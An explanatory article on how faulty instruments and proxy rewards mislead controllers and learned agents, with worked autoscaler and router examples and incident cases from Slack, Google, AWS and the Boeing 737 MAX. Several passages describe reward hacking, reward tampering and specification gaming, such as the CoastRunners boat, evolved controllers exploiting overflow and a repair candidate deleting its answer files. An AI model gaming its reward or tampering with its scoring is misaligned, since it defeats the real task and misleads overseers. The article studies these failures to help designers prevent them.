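# How faults and proxy signals mislead learned control agents

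## What a learned controller sees, what it is scored on and what it is for

A controller reads measurements from a system and repeatedly chooses actions to keep that system in a desired state. Examples include a thermostat and the software that decides how many servers run a website. Engineers usually hand-write the rule that turns readings into actions, but a learned control agent gets its rule from training. During training, a program tries many actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards the actions that score well.

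The controller's readings and its score are both proxies, measurable quantities that normally move along with what the designer wants from the system. The designer relies on proxies because instruments often can't measure this intended objective directly, as when the goal is for visitors to get what they came for. If a part of the system or one of its instruments breaks, a proxy may still look normal, or even improve, while the outcome it stands for gets worse, and the controller keeps acting on the proxy.

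### A web service and its autoscaler

Suppose an online shop runs on ten servers. Visitors come in waves, so the owner uses an autoscaler, a controller that adds servers when demand appears to rise and removes them when it appears to fall. The owner wants every visitor to get a correct page quickly, and does not want to pay for idle servers. The owner can express part of this goal as a service-level objective (SLO), a target such as answering 99.9% of requests within 200 milliseconds. The autoscaler gets its information from telemetry, the stream of measurements that a running system reports, such as processor load and response time.

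Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, a manual page for a widely used system that runs programs across many machines, gives the standard hand-written rule:

desired servers = current servers × measured load ÷ target load, rounded up

(Kubernetes counts copies of a program, which it calls pods, rather than machines, but the arithmetic is the same.) Suppose the target is an average processor load of 60%, and a sale pushes the ten servers to 90%. The autoscaler calculates 10 × 90 ÷ 60 = 15 and adds five servers. If the work spreads evenly, the same traffic now loads each server to 60%, and the next calculation gives fifteen again. By default the controller repeats this every 15 seconds and does nothing when the measured load is within 10% of the target, so ten servers at 64% stay at ten. Before removing any, it takes the highest of its recommendations from the last five minutes, so that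 a short lull doesn't cause it to remove servers.

The formula holds processor load near a target and has no term for visitors. The owner normally gets fast pages because a server at 60% load has room to answer quickly, but the formula includes no check that this assumption holds for the shop.

### Putting a trained policy in the loop

A learned autoscaler replaces the formula with a rule produced by reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by trying actions and scoring the results. The usual terms follow Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a loop between an agent and its environment, which engineers call the controller and the controlled system. At each step the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later it receives a numerical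 reward and a new state. The policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state, and the learning method adjusts the policy from experience.

For the shop, the state is everything about the service that affects what happens next, including how many requests are waiting, which servers are healthy and whether the database is responding. The actions might be to add servers, remove servers or leave the number alone. With invented numbers, the reward for each interval might be 1 point if the service met its SLO and 0 if it did not, minus 0.02 for every server running. This is a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what the owner wants. An interval that meets the target with fifteen servers earns 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, while one that misses it with ten servers earns −0.20.

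Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the discounted return, which adds up future rewards and counts later ones for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose new servers take one interval to start. Adding five to an overloaded ten earns −0.30 at first, since the owner pays for fifteen while the service still misses its target, and 0.70 in every interval after that. Holding at ten earns −0.20 each time. With γ at 0.9, adding is worth −0.30 + 6.30 = 6.0 and holding is worth −2.0. With γ at 0 only the next reward counts, and holding wins, by −0.20 to −0.30. So even when the reward is sensible, the choice of how far ahead to count can change which behaviour training favours.

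The chapter stresses the importance of the reward, which has to express "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program that earns points for taking pieces may learn to take them even when this loses the game.

### Readings that fit more than one state

The basic version of this framework, the Markov decision process, assumes that the agent always receives the true state. Autoscalers receive only an observation, made up of a few averages, some of them late, about a system with thousands of components. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out the version that fits this situation, the partially observed Markov decision process. In this kind of decision problem, actions change the true state, but the agent gets only clues about that state, and several different states can produce the same clue.

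Their example is a robot in an office building whose sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. A policy that chooses each action from the latest observation alone will do the same thing in every place that looks the same. Autoscalers have this problem too. Processor load is low on a quiet night, but it is also low when servers are waiting on another part of the system that has stalled, as Slack's were in its outage of January 2021.

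Memory helps an agent distinguish states that look the same. Kaelbling and colleagues have the agent carry a belief state, which is a list of probabilities, one for each state the world might be in. In their example, four cells sit in a row. The third is the goal and looks different; the other three look identical. A robot starts in one of those three, with equal probability, and tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. After one attempt without reaching the goal, the probabilities for the first, second and fourth cells are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Although the robot has observed the same thing both times, its history gives it fairly strong evidence that it is in the last cell.

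The method also assigns value to actions that produce information. For instance, an autoscaler could send a test purchase through the shop before removing servers. But the calculation assumes a complete and correct model of how the world behaves and how observations arise. If the designer's list of states omits "database stalled", the controller can't assign that state any probability, however much history it has. Designers are likely to leave out faults or describe them badly, so relying on memory alone seems unwise.

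### Where signal and purpose part

In the shop, a mismatch between the signal and the purpose can arise in the observation, in the measurement used to calculate the reward, or in the definition of the reward.

An observation can misreport the state. If all ten servers are running at 90% but the load readings for five are stuck at 30%, the average reading is 60%. That is exactly the target, so the proportional rule keeps the service at ten servers while pages slow down. A learned policy that acts on the same average is equally vulnerable. The reward plays no part in this failure, because a policy can run without one once training is over.

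Now suppose the load readings are fine, but the program that times responses has crashed and keeps repeating its last figure, 99.95% within 200 milliseconds. The definition of the reward hasn't changed, but the agent now receives the point for meeting the SLO whatever visitors experience. This is a corrupted reward, one that differs from the reward the designer defined because the measurement behind it was wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) write the observed reward in each state s as C_s(true reward). Where the instruments work, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. With the crashed timer, an agent running fifteen servers that miss the target should earn −0.30 but receives 0.70. Everitt and colleagues point out that this kind of error is also harder to deal with than ordinary noise because it need not average out. In this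 example, running the agent for more intervals with the crashed timer would provide no more information about response times.

The last possibility is that the designer defined the reward badly, even though every instrument measures it correctly. Suppose the SLO counts any response within 200 milliseconds, including an error page. Two overloaded servers that immediately turn away nearly every customer would then meet the target and earn 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, while fifteen servers that complete sales would earn 0.70.

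OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the best-known real case, an agent that the researchers trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the agent learned to circle in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) traces the behaviour to reward shaping, the practice of giving rewards on the way to a goal to make learning easier. In this case, the agent could earn more from those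 rewards than from finishing the race.

Nothing in the boat race game was broken, but Everitt and colleagues still class it as reward corruption because the observed score differs from what the designers had in mind. Their mathematics is largely the same whatever causes the difference, but the cause matters a good deal to someone who has to fix the system. Restarting the crashed timer repairs the shop's reward, while the boat would have stayed in the lagoon even with perfect instruments.

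The failures can also coincide. If the policy and the reward both use the same response-time figure, a single crash corrupts both the policy's input and the reward, and comparing the two will not reveal the error.

### Misled by a fault, or trained to profit from it

While the crashed timer repeats its good figure, the reward for each interval is 1 − 0.02 × the number of servers, so running fewer servers always gives a higher reward. The reward is 0.70 with fifteen servers and 0.94 with three.

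The effect of the fault depends on whether the agent is still learning. If the designer froze the policy before release, the false reading may lead to wrong actions but does not change the policy. Once an engineer restarts the timer, the policy receives good readings and behaves as it did before, though the outage may have done its damage by then. If training continues during the fault, each removal of a server brings a higher reward, and the updates make removal more likely. Restarting the timer does not undo those updates, so the agent will keep favoring removal until further training on good data gradually corrects it.

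An agent can also learn to cause the fault. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and then reports the maximum reward. Training on the observed reward will favour standing in the shower. The equivalent in the shop would be an autoscaler that sometimes starts twenty servers at once, which crashes the timer, and then collects high rewards. The agent needs nothing like a plan to learn this, because training makes the sequence more frequent when it scores well.

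The textbook framework places the computation of the reward outside the agent, where the agent cannot change it at will. Krakovna and colleagues note that this assumption can hold in a sealed simulation but fail in the real world, where the reward is a file or a process on a computer that the agent's actions may reach. Corrupting the process that generates the reward is called reward tampering. It is hard to separate from ordinary exploitation of a badly defined reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) observe in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that a reward function could in principle penalise all tampering, provided the state records its effects. Any tampering could then be called a flaw in the definition.

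### Reward hacking and its neighbours

Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly on the intended objective. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ranks some policy above another when the true reward ranks them the other way round, and they prove that this is very hard to avoid. Running two servers that return error pages and running fifteen that process sales are such a pair of policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a baseline policy to set the threshold for "doing badly", which in a traffic example is typical human driving. For the shop, a natural baseline would be the proportional rule that the agent replaced.

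Krakovna and colleagues use "specification gaming" to mean behaviour that meets the literal wording of a task without producing the outcome the designer intended. The term overlaps heavily with reward hacking, but it covers more than the reward. Their idea of a specification includes the training environment, so exploiting a simulator bug also counts.

Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure, because the training reward can be correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for an agent that keeps its skills under new conditions but applies them to the wrong goal. This requires some quantity that tracks the intended objective during training and stops tracking it afterwards. For example, an autoscaler trained only in months when the database never stalled could learn to hold processor load at 60% and earn high, accurate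 rewards for it. During its first stall, it would still competently hold load at 60%, even though doing so is useless then. If it acted erratically during the stall, that would be a loss of capability instead. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition from reinforcement learning to any kind of learning.

Goodhart's law is the older and looser observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The law describes the effect of optimising a proxy, so it fits the boat well but fits the five stuck load readings poorly, since those would mislead even a hand-written rule never trained to maximise anything.

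## How a fault comes to look like a normal condition

During a fault, a controller often responds in a way that would be right in normal operation, because the fault changes a measurement the same way a harmless condition would. The response does damage during the fault, and if it leaves the measurement unchanged, the controller repeats it.

### The same low reading on a quiet night and in a stall

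A hypothetical service has 100 servers and a target processor load of 60%. Measured load falls to 30%, so the proportional rule gives 100 × 30 ÷ 60 = 50 servers. This is the right number if load fell because half the visitors left. The 50 remaining servers then handle the reduced traffic at 60% load each, and the next calculation gives 50 again.

Now suppose it is a busy day and load fell because the database behind the servers slowed down. A server program handles requests with a fixed number of threads, each of which works on one request at a time until it is finished. Say each server has 90 threads and one processor, and each request needs 10 milliseconds of processor time. Normally 60 requests a second reach each server, which keeps the processor busy 60% of the time. Each request takes a tenth of a second from start to finish, so only about six threads (60 × 0.1) are busy at any moment.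 When the slow database stretches each request to three seconds, the 90 threads can finish only 90 ÷ 3 = 30 requests a second. The processor is then busy only 30% of the time, even though requests are arriving twice as fast as the server can finish them.

| For each server | Quiet night | Stalled database |
|---|---|---|
| Requests arriving per second | 30 | 60 |
| Requests finished per second | 30 | 30 |
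| Processor load | 30% | 30% |
| Busy threads, out of 90 | 3 | 90 |
| Processor load after removing half the servers | 60% | 30% |

The rule also gives 50 servers during the stall, but this cut does not bring load back to the target. Each remaining server receives 120 requests a second and still finishes 30, so load stays at 30% and the rule next gives 25 servers. With 6,000 requests arriving every second, the service finishes 3,000 with 100 servers, 1,500 with 50 and 750 with 25. This assumes that the database stays equally slow as fewer requests reach it. If the cuts relieved it, load would partly recover. Kubernetes waits five minutes before removing servers, which would delay these cuts but not prevent them if the stall lasted longer.

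### Slack's outage of 4 January 2021

The workplace messaging company Slack describes a real case in *Slack's Outage on January 4th 2021*. That day was the first working day of the year for many users. Their apps had little saved data after the holidays, so they downloaded more than usual. Slack rents its machines from Amazon Web Services (AWS). One of the AWS hubs connecting Slack's internal networks did not grow fast enough to carry the traffic and began to drop packets, the small units in which networks carry data.

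Slack (2021), in its formal root-cause report, dates the first packet loss to about 6:00 a.m. Pacific time. Users noticed little at first. At 6:57 Slack was still delivering 99% of messages, compared with more than 99.999% normally. But slow requests, which made up only 1% of incoming requests, were using about 40% of server time. At 7:00 Slack received its usual hourly burst of reminders and other automated messages. The web servers ran out of capacity, and Slack went down.

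Slack's autoscaler used two signals, processor use and the share of worker threads in use. While threads waited for the network, processor use fell, and the autoscaler removed servers. Slack's engineering account describes this cut as moderate without giving a number, and the formal report leaves it out, so the cut probably contributed less to the outage than the network did. The cut also hindered the repair, because several engineers who had logged in to the servers to investigate lost their connections when the autoscaler shut those machines down. The engineers then switched off automatic removal.

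As the network got worse, more threads were waiting, which raised thread use. High thread use normally means heavy demand, so between 7:01 and 7:15 the autoscaler tried to add 1,200 servers. Surfing Complexity's *Slack's Jan 2021 outage*, an outside engineer's commentary, compares this to what Netflix engineers call a hammer rule, an emergency rule that quickly adds a lot of capacity. Adding servers was reasonable, since Slack needed more than usual while the network was poor, but adding so many at once caused problems.

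Every new server had to pass through Slack's provisioning service, which configures and tests machines before they take traffic. That service depended on the same failing network, and it also reached the operating system's limit on open files and an AWS quota. Setup times grew until they hit a 30-minute cut-off, which left Slack with many half-built servers that could not answer requests. These still counted towards the autoscaler's maximum, so the number of servers also became a bad proxy for capacity, and the group reached its size limit while it was short of working machines.

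Slack had lost the dashboards and alerts that engineers would normally use to diagnose the problem early in the incident. The dashboards and alerts ran in a different network from the database that held their data, so they too depended on the overloaded hub. Engineers could still query the measurements by hand, but this was much slower. They couldn't start replacement dashboard servers, because those needed the provisioning service. Around 8:05 they found the open-file problem, and at 8:13 they raised the limit. Most customers could use Slack again by 9:15, and errors returned to normal at 10:40, once AWS had finished adding network capacity.

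Within minutes, Slack's two signals had pushed the autoscaler in opposite directions. Low processor use suggested a quiet period, and high thread use suggested a surge. Together, the readings fit servers that are waiting for something else, since a quiet period leaves most threads free and an ordinary surge keeps processors busy. Slack's account mentions no rule that looked for this combination. As part of its follow-up work, the company promised to review the metrics it uses for scaling.

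### The broken server that looks idle

A load balancer is a controller that decides which server handles each request. *Load Balancing in the Datacenter*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, describes a policy in which each sender counts its active (unanswered) requests to each server and picks from the servers with the fewest. Overloaded servers answer slowly, so their counts rise and new traffic goes elsewhere.

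A badly broken server can answer every request with an error, which is often much quicker than doing the work. Its count of active requests stays low, like that of a healthy server with spare capacity, so senders give it more traffic. Google's engineers call this sinkholing and write that they learned about it from bad experience.

Suppose nine of ten servers answer correctly in 100 milliseconds, and the tenth returns an error in 1 millisecond. If the policy keeps the number of active requests equal across servers, the broken server finishes 100 requests in the time each healthy one takes to finish one. It therefore receives 100 of every 109 requests, so about 92% of all requests fail.

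Google's fix was to count recent errors as if they were active requests. Each failure now raises the broken server's count, so the policy moves traffic away from it just as it would from an overloaded machine. The fix changed the measurement and left the rule for choosing a server as it was.

The fix depends on recognising errors. A server that quickly returned blank pages marked as successes would still look idle. The count is a rough proxy even when servers are healthy. In Google's example, one machine can process twice as many requests as another, but both may show the same count if most of each request's time is waiting for the network.

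Adding more measures of load doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Load is not what you should balance* (2023) presents Prequal, a load balancer that Google uses for YouTube, and considers a server that instantly returns errors for only some of its requests. The response time of the successful requests, the number of requests in progress and processor use can all make this server look less loaded than it should for the traffic it receives. An engineer who compared these measures would find that they agreed. Prequal includes some defences against sinkholing, in which a faulty server attracts more traffic because it looks lightly loaded, but the paper doesn't give the details.

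Healthy machines can also look broken. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an October 2025 outage in which new servers entered service before their network settings had reached them. Health checks on working machines alternated between failing and passing, so the load balancers kept removing and restoring capacity. The changing results put extra load on the checking system, which delayed its checks and triggered an automatic failover that took still more capacity out of service. AWS engineers ended the problem by turning off the automatic failover, which let the healthy machines return to service.

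### One angle sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The processor readings at Slack and the request counts at Google were accurate. In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, however, the instrument itself gave wrong readings.

The instrument measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX's engines are larger than its predecessor's and mounted further forward, and at high angles they made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing's fix included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

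The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how MCAS originally worked. MCAS activated when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on speed. It then moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Once the measured angle had dropped far enough, MCAS moved the stabiliser back. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

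The aircraft had an angle sensor on each side, and MCAS used only one on each flight. When Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, its left sensor was reading about 21° higher than its right. KNKT concluded that a repair company had most likely miscalibrated the left sensor before mechanics fitted it to the aircraft the day before the flight. The aircraft's computers monitored the sensor's circuits and would have discarded a reading if they had detected a fault there, but a miscalibrated sensor can have working circuits.

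MCAS therefore received a reading like that of an aircraft close to a stall. In a real approach to a stall, lowering the nose brings the measured angle down and MCAS stops. Here the false 21° kept the reading high, so the commands continued. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator NTSB, counts more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in roughly the last six minutes before the crash, which killed all 189 people on board. The crew countered all but the final few movements, which they only partly reversed. By the end, the force needed on the control column exceeded 100 pounds, against a regulatory limit of 75.

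Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Shortly after take-off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5°, about 59° above the reading from the right one, and MCAS again pushed the nose down. The NTSB found that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the left sensor's vane.

As at Slack, the people in charge lacked a display that could have helped. Boeing had intended every MAX to show a warning when the two angle sensors disagreed by at least 10° for ten seconds. By mistake, the software showed the warning only on aircraft with an optional angle gauge, which about 20% of airlines had chosen and Lion Air had not. Meanwhile, the bad sensor set off a stall warning and messages about airspeed and altitude. KNKT found that these multiple alerts obscured the real problem.

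On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same sensor fault. They noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself, cut the power to its motor and reached their destination. So a crew could recover from the fault, but Boeing had assumed that pilots would do so reliably and within seconds. The reliance on a single sensor is one of nine contributing factors that KNKT lists. Others include maintenance, missing guidance on MCAS and poor coordination in the cockpit.

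According to the NTSB, Boeing's safety tests simulated an unintended stabiliser movement to see how pilots coped, but never the false angle reading that could cause it. The pilots in the simulator therefore didn't face the other alarms that come with a bad sensor. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors and to reject a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5°. The FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, says MCAS can now activate only once for each high-angle event and must stop while the pilots still have enough control to fly the aircraft.

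### How much a second reading is worth

At Slack, at Google and on the 737 MAX, each system already had information that could have distinguished the fault from the harmless condition. Slack had thread measurements, Google's senders received the error messages, and the aircraft had another angle sensor. The original rules either did not use this information or did not combine it with the reading they were based on.

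Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives a way to work out how much such information is worth. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service has a fault in 1% of intervals. Processor load is low in 90% of the faulty intervals and in 5% of the healthy ones. When load is low, the probability of a fault is:

P(fault | low load) = (0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

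Out of 10,000 intervals, 100 are faulty, and 90 of those have low load. Of the 9,900 healthy intervals, 495 have low load. So 90 of the 585 low-load intervals, or about 15%, are faulty.

A low reading makes a fault much more likely, but a quiet period is still 5.5 times as likely as a fault. An engineer who checked how often removing servers was the right choice would find that it usually was. But removing servers saves money on average only if the loss it causes during a fault is less than 5.5 times what it saves in a quiet interval. For most businesses, an outage surely costs more than 5.5 times as much as a few minutes of idle servers.

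Suppose the autoscaler also reads thread use, and nearly all threads are busy in 90% of the low-load intervals with a fault and in 1% of those without one. That reading then occurs in 81 of the 90 faulty intervals and about 5 of the 495 healthy ones, so when it appears, the probability of a fault is 81 out of 86, or about 94%. An autoscaler that reads both low load and busy threads has good reason not to change the number of servers.

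The factor of 90 has to hold among intervals where load is already low. A second processor gauge on the same server would show low load in nearly all of these intervals, faulty or healthy, so it would barely change the 15%. On the 737 MAX, a second gauge of the same quantity was very useful because the fault was in the first gauge. The choice of extra reading depends on the fault the designer is worried about, and several faults may need several different readings.

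### What learning would and would not change

Engineers wrote Slack's autoscaling rules, Google's load-balancing policy and MCAS by hand, so these cases are only indirect evidence about learned agents. They are still direct evidence about how faults distort measurements.

A learned agent also can't tell a quiet night from a stall if its observations of the two are identical, and more training would not change that.

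Learning could help when the observations differ. If a policy receives both processor load and thread use, and its training includes stalls as well as quiet nights, it could learn to keep servers running when load is low but all threads are in use, even if no engineer had thought to write that rule. A policy with memory could also learn from the results of its own actions. In the example with 100 servers, removing half of them doubles the load on a quiet night but leaves it unchanged in a stall. A much smaller cut might also distinguish the two, and would do less harm if the servers were stalled.

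Learning could also make the problem worse, since a router trained to get fast responses might come to prefer the broken server, which a fixed rule cannot learn to do. Repairs may be harder too. Google's engineers could see that their count left out errors, and change the count. In a trained neural network, the equivalent mistake may be spread over many parameters, and engineers would probably have to change the inputs or the training data, retrain the network, and check that its other behaviour was unaffected. But repairing hand-written rules can also be slow, and the FAA spent more than 22 months reviewing the changes to MCAS.

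Whether an agent recognizes a fault depends largely on whether its training data include faults, and ordinary operating records contain few. Surfing Complexity points out that operators try to keep systems far from their limits, so they get little experience of what happens near them. An agent trained on their records would also lack that experience. Simulated faults can help, but Boeing's tests show the risk of leaving things out of a simulation. If a designer simulates a stall by lowering processor load without also filling up the threads, the agent will learn a pattern that real stalls don't produce.

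A policy trained only on healthy data is even worse off. In the Bayes example, healthy records would show that 5% of healthy intervals have low load and that low load with full threads is rare. But they would not show that 1% of intervals have a fault or that 90% of faults produce low load, so nobody could use them to calculate the 15% or the 94%. The policy could at most flag the combination as unusual, and unusual readings are sometimes harmless.

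Healthy data also can't show what an action would do during a fault. Imagine two services with identical healthy records. When requests slow down in the first, adding servers helps, as it eventually did at Slack. In the second, the added servers send more requests to an already overloaded database and slow it further. The two services need opposite responses, but training on their healthy records would produce the same policy for both, no matter how much healthy data was collected.

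## How a fault enters the reward and is learned

An agent cannot learn what to do in a fault from records of fault-free operation, and it can learn the wrong behavior from records made during a fault. If a fault changes the reward while training continues, the policy can still be affected after the fault is repaired, as with the shop's crashed timer.

### A router that learns to prefer the broken server

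Suppose a learning router divides requests between two servers. Server A answers correctly in 100 milliseconds. Server B normally takes 120, but it breaks and starts returning errors in 5. The reward for each request is minus the response time, so A earns −100 and the broken B earns −5. For each server, the router keeps an estimate of the reward it can expect there. After each request, it moves that server's estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it has just received:

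new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

The router normally picks the server with the higher estimate, but sends one request in 20 to the other server in case conditions have changed. Before the fault, its estimates are −100 for A and −120 for B.

| Requests sent to B since it broke | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Preferred server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −120 | A |
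| 1 | −100 | −108.5 | A |
| 2 | −100 | −98.2 | B |
| 10 | −100 | −45.1 | B |
| 50 | −100 | −5.6 | B |

B's estimate overtakes A's after two requests to B. This takes about 40 requests in all, because the router tries B on one request in 20. The router then sends 19 requests in 20 to B, and all of those fail. The result is the same as in Google's sinkholing, but here no engineer wrote a rule that favours fast errors, and all the instruments are working. B's estimate settles at −5, which correctly predicts the reward, so more training cannot help while B stays broken.

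Once an engineer repairs B, the router corrects itself fairly quickly because it is sending B nearly all the traffic. After 17 requests that each take 120 milliseconds, B's estimate falls below A's again. But if the designer freezes the policy during the fault, the preference for B is permanent. A router with a neural network that takes each server's recent response times as inputs might also learn a more general preference for any server that replies in 5 milliseconds, including servers that break later.

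An error in the other direction, which makes a good option look bad, lasts longer. Suppose both servers are healthy, but a network glitch makes one request to A time out after 10 seconds. The router records a reward of −10,000, and A's estimate drops from −100 to −1,090. The router then sends only one request in 20 to A. It takes 38 successful tries, or about 760 requests in total, to bring A's estimate back above B's −120. Agents tend to return to options they overrate, which corrects the estimate if the fault has ended, but they avoid options they underrate. In this example, though, the longer-lasting error does much less harm, since it makes most visitors wait an extra 20 milliseconds, while the broken server gives them nothing.

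The obvious repair is to subtract a penalty P for each error. B's reward is then −5 − P, and the router prefers A only if this is less than −100, so P must be more than 95. The threshold changes with the circumstances. In a busy hour when A takes 400 milliseconds, P must be more than 395. If B answers correctly in 80 milliseconds and returns a fast error for only one request in 100, its average reward is below A's only when P is more than 2,075, though the owner might be happy to use B in that case. P represents how much extra waiting the owner would accept to avoid one error, so it makes more sense to choose it on that basis than to pick the smallest number that fixes a known fault. The penalty also has no effect on errors that the router can't recognise.

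### Zeros, gaps and early endings

The router's timer was accurate. Wrong rewards can also come from the rules that decide what to record when a measurement is missing.

Suppose a logging program writes 0 whenever a measurement is missing. If the reward is minus the response time, 0 is the best possible score, which no working server can match, but if the reward is the number of completed sales, 0 is the worst. Filling gaps with zero can therefore teach an agent to seek or avoid a fault, depending on whether 0 is a good or bad score.

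A numerical error had this effect in a 1997 simulation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft on a carrier. Evolution is a form of training in which a program scores many candidate controllers, keeps the best and varies them to produce the next generation. Each simulated aircraft hooked onto a cable attached to two drums, and the controller adjusted the pressure on the drums. A good controller would stop the aircraft quickly without too much stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

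Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bugs in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulator. The controllers were producing forces too large for the computer to store, so the stored number rolled over to zero. Zero force meant no stress, which earned a perfect score, though a real aircraft would have faced an enormous force. The controllers triggered this fault through their own actions, much as the imaginary autoscaler could learn to crash its timer.

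In another case from the same collection, a system was evolving repairs for a faulty program and scored each candidate by how closely its output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files. With the answers missing, the scoring program gave every candidate a perfect score, although they were all still broken. Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions, partly because they were interesting, so the collection doesn't show how often such failures happen.

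Leaving failures out of an average can also raise the reward. Suppose a service answers 80 requests in 100 milliseconds each and 20 slow ones in 900, for an average of 260 milliseconds. It then becomes overloaded and abandons the slow requests. If the monitoring program averages only completed requests, the average falls to 100 milliseconds, although a fifth of the requests now go unanswered. Counting each abandoned request as 10 seconds would give an average of 2,080 milliseconds. An autoscaler trained on the average for completed requests could learn to run too few servers, especially if its reward also includes a penalty for each server.

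Crashes cause a related problem when they end a training episode, which is one run of the task. The learner adds up the rewards until the episode ends and normally counts nothing after that. If every reward is negative, an agent can score higher by ending the episode early. A router that handles 1,000 requests at −100 each scores −100,000, but one that crashes the service after ten requests scores −1,000. If the rewards are positive, an agent that crashes misses all the rewards it could have received later.

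Lehman and colleagues also describe a 1997 class tournament in which students' programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved player learned to open with a move extremely far away. Its opponents' programs expanded their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, so the evolved player won by forfeit.

How the learner should treat the end of a record depends on why the record stopped. If the logging failed but the service kept running, the learner should estimate the rewards that came after the record ended. Doing the same after the service crashed would credit the agent with rewards it could not have earned. It may not be possible to tell from the log which of these happened.

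### Wrongly good and wrongly bad rewards

In the router example, one fault made a bad result look good and another made a good result look bad. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) call these errors false positive and false negative rewards, and compare them directly in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*.

In Lin and colleagues' test task, an agent had to move the tip of a robot arm to a target position. The agent observed the tip's position in three dimensions and controlled its movement. The true reward was positive when the tip came within a set distance of the target and negative otherwise. In one set of training runs, they changed negative rewards to positive ones with a fixed probability, and in another they changed positive rewards to negative ones. They trained the agent with the standard reinforcement learning algorithm DDPG and a technique called goal relabelling, which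 reuses a failed attempt by treating the position the arm reached as the target.

The agent learned the task even with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as the rate of false positives rose. Lin and colleagues explain that a false positive encourages the agent to return to the wrong place. After a false negative, the agent can still learn from the other times it reached the target and was correctly rewarded, though it may learn more slowly.

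Success is rare, which probably explains part of the difference. If the arm is at its target on one step in 100, changing 10% of the negative rewards creates about ten false successes for every real one, while changing 10% of the positive rewards removes only one real success in ten. Goal relabelling may also have made false negatives less harmful, because it gives the learner many more successes.

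The errors in this experiment were random, so over many steps the target still earned more on average than anywhere else. Faults are often worse because they persist. The broken server, for example, returned a fast error every time, so it scored higher than the working server however many requests the router sent. The experiment supports treating false positives as the more urgent problem, but it probably understates the damage from a persistent false positive. It also covers only one simple task.

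### Why rewards alone cannot reveal the error

Everitt and colleagues examined mathematically whether an agent could protect itself by learning which rewards to distrust. In their model, the agent receives only the observed reward C_s(R(s)), where R(s) is the true reward in state s and C_s is the corruption there. It doesn't know R or C, only which combinations of them are possible. They measure the agent's performance by regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for the world it is in. Worst-case regret is the largest such loss across all the possible worlds.

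They prove that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no policy can have a worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which good and bad rewards are swapped and the corruption hides the swap. Suppose the router's rewards run from 0 to 1, and it observes 0.20 from A and 0.95 from B. In one world these are the true rewards. In the mirror world the true rewards are 0.80 for A and 0.05 for B, and the corruption turns each reward into one minus itself. The observations are identical, so the router cannot tell which world it is in. Always choosing B loses nothing in the first world and 0.75 per request in the mirror world, and always choosing A loses 0.75 in the first and nothing in the mirror world. Choosing A or B with equal probability loses 0.375 per request on average in both worlds, half the worst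 figure and the best that any policy can guarantee.

This no-free-lunch theorem assumes no connection between the true and the observed reward. Engineers usually know more than that, but Everitt and colleagues also prove that some natural extra knowledge does not solve the problem. They assume that only a limited number of states are corrupt, that most states have fairly high rewards, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even then, an agent that knows rewards may be corrupt and tries to maximise the true reward does almost as badly as possible in some worlds. With ten states that might be corrupt, its long-run regret can reach 0.9 per step, out of a possible 1. The agent ends up in the state that looks best and has no way to find out whether that state is corrupt.

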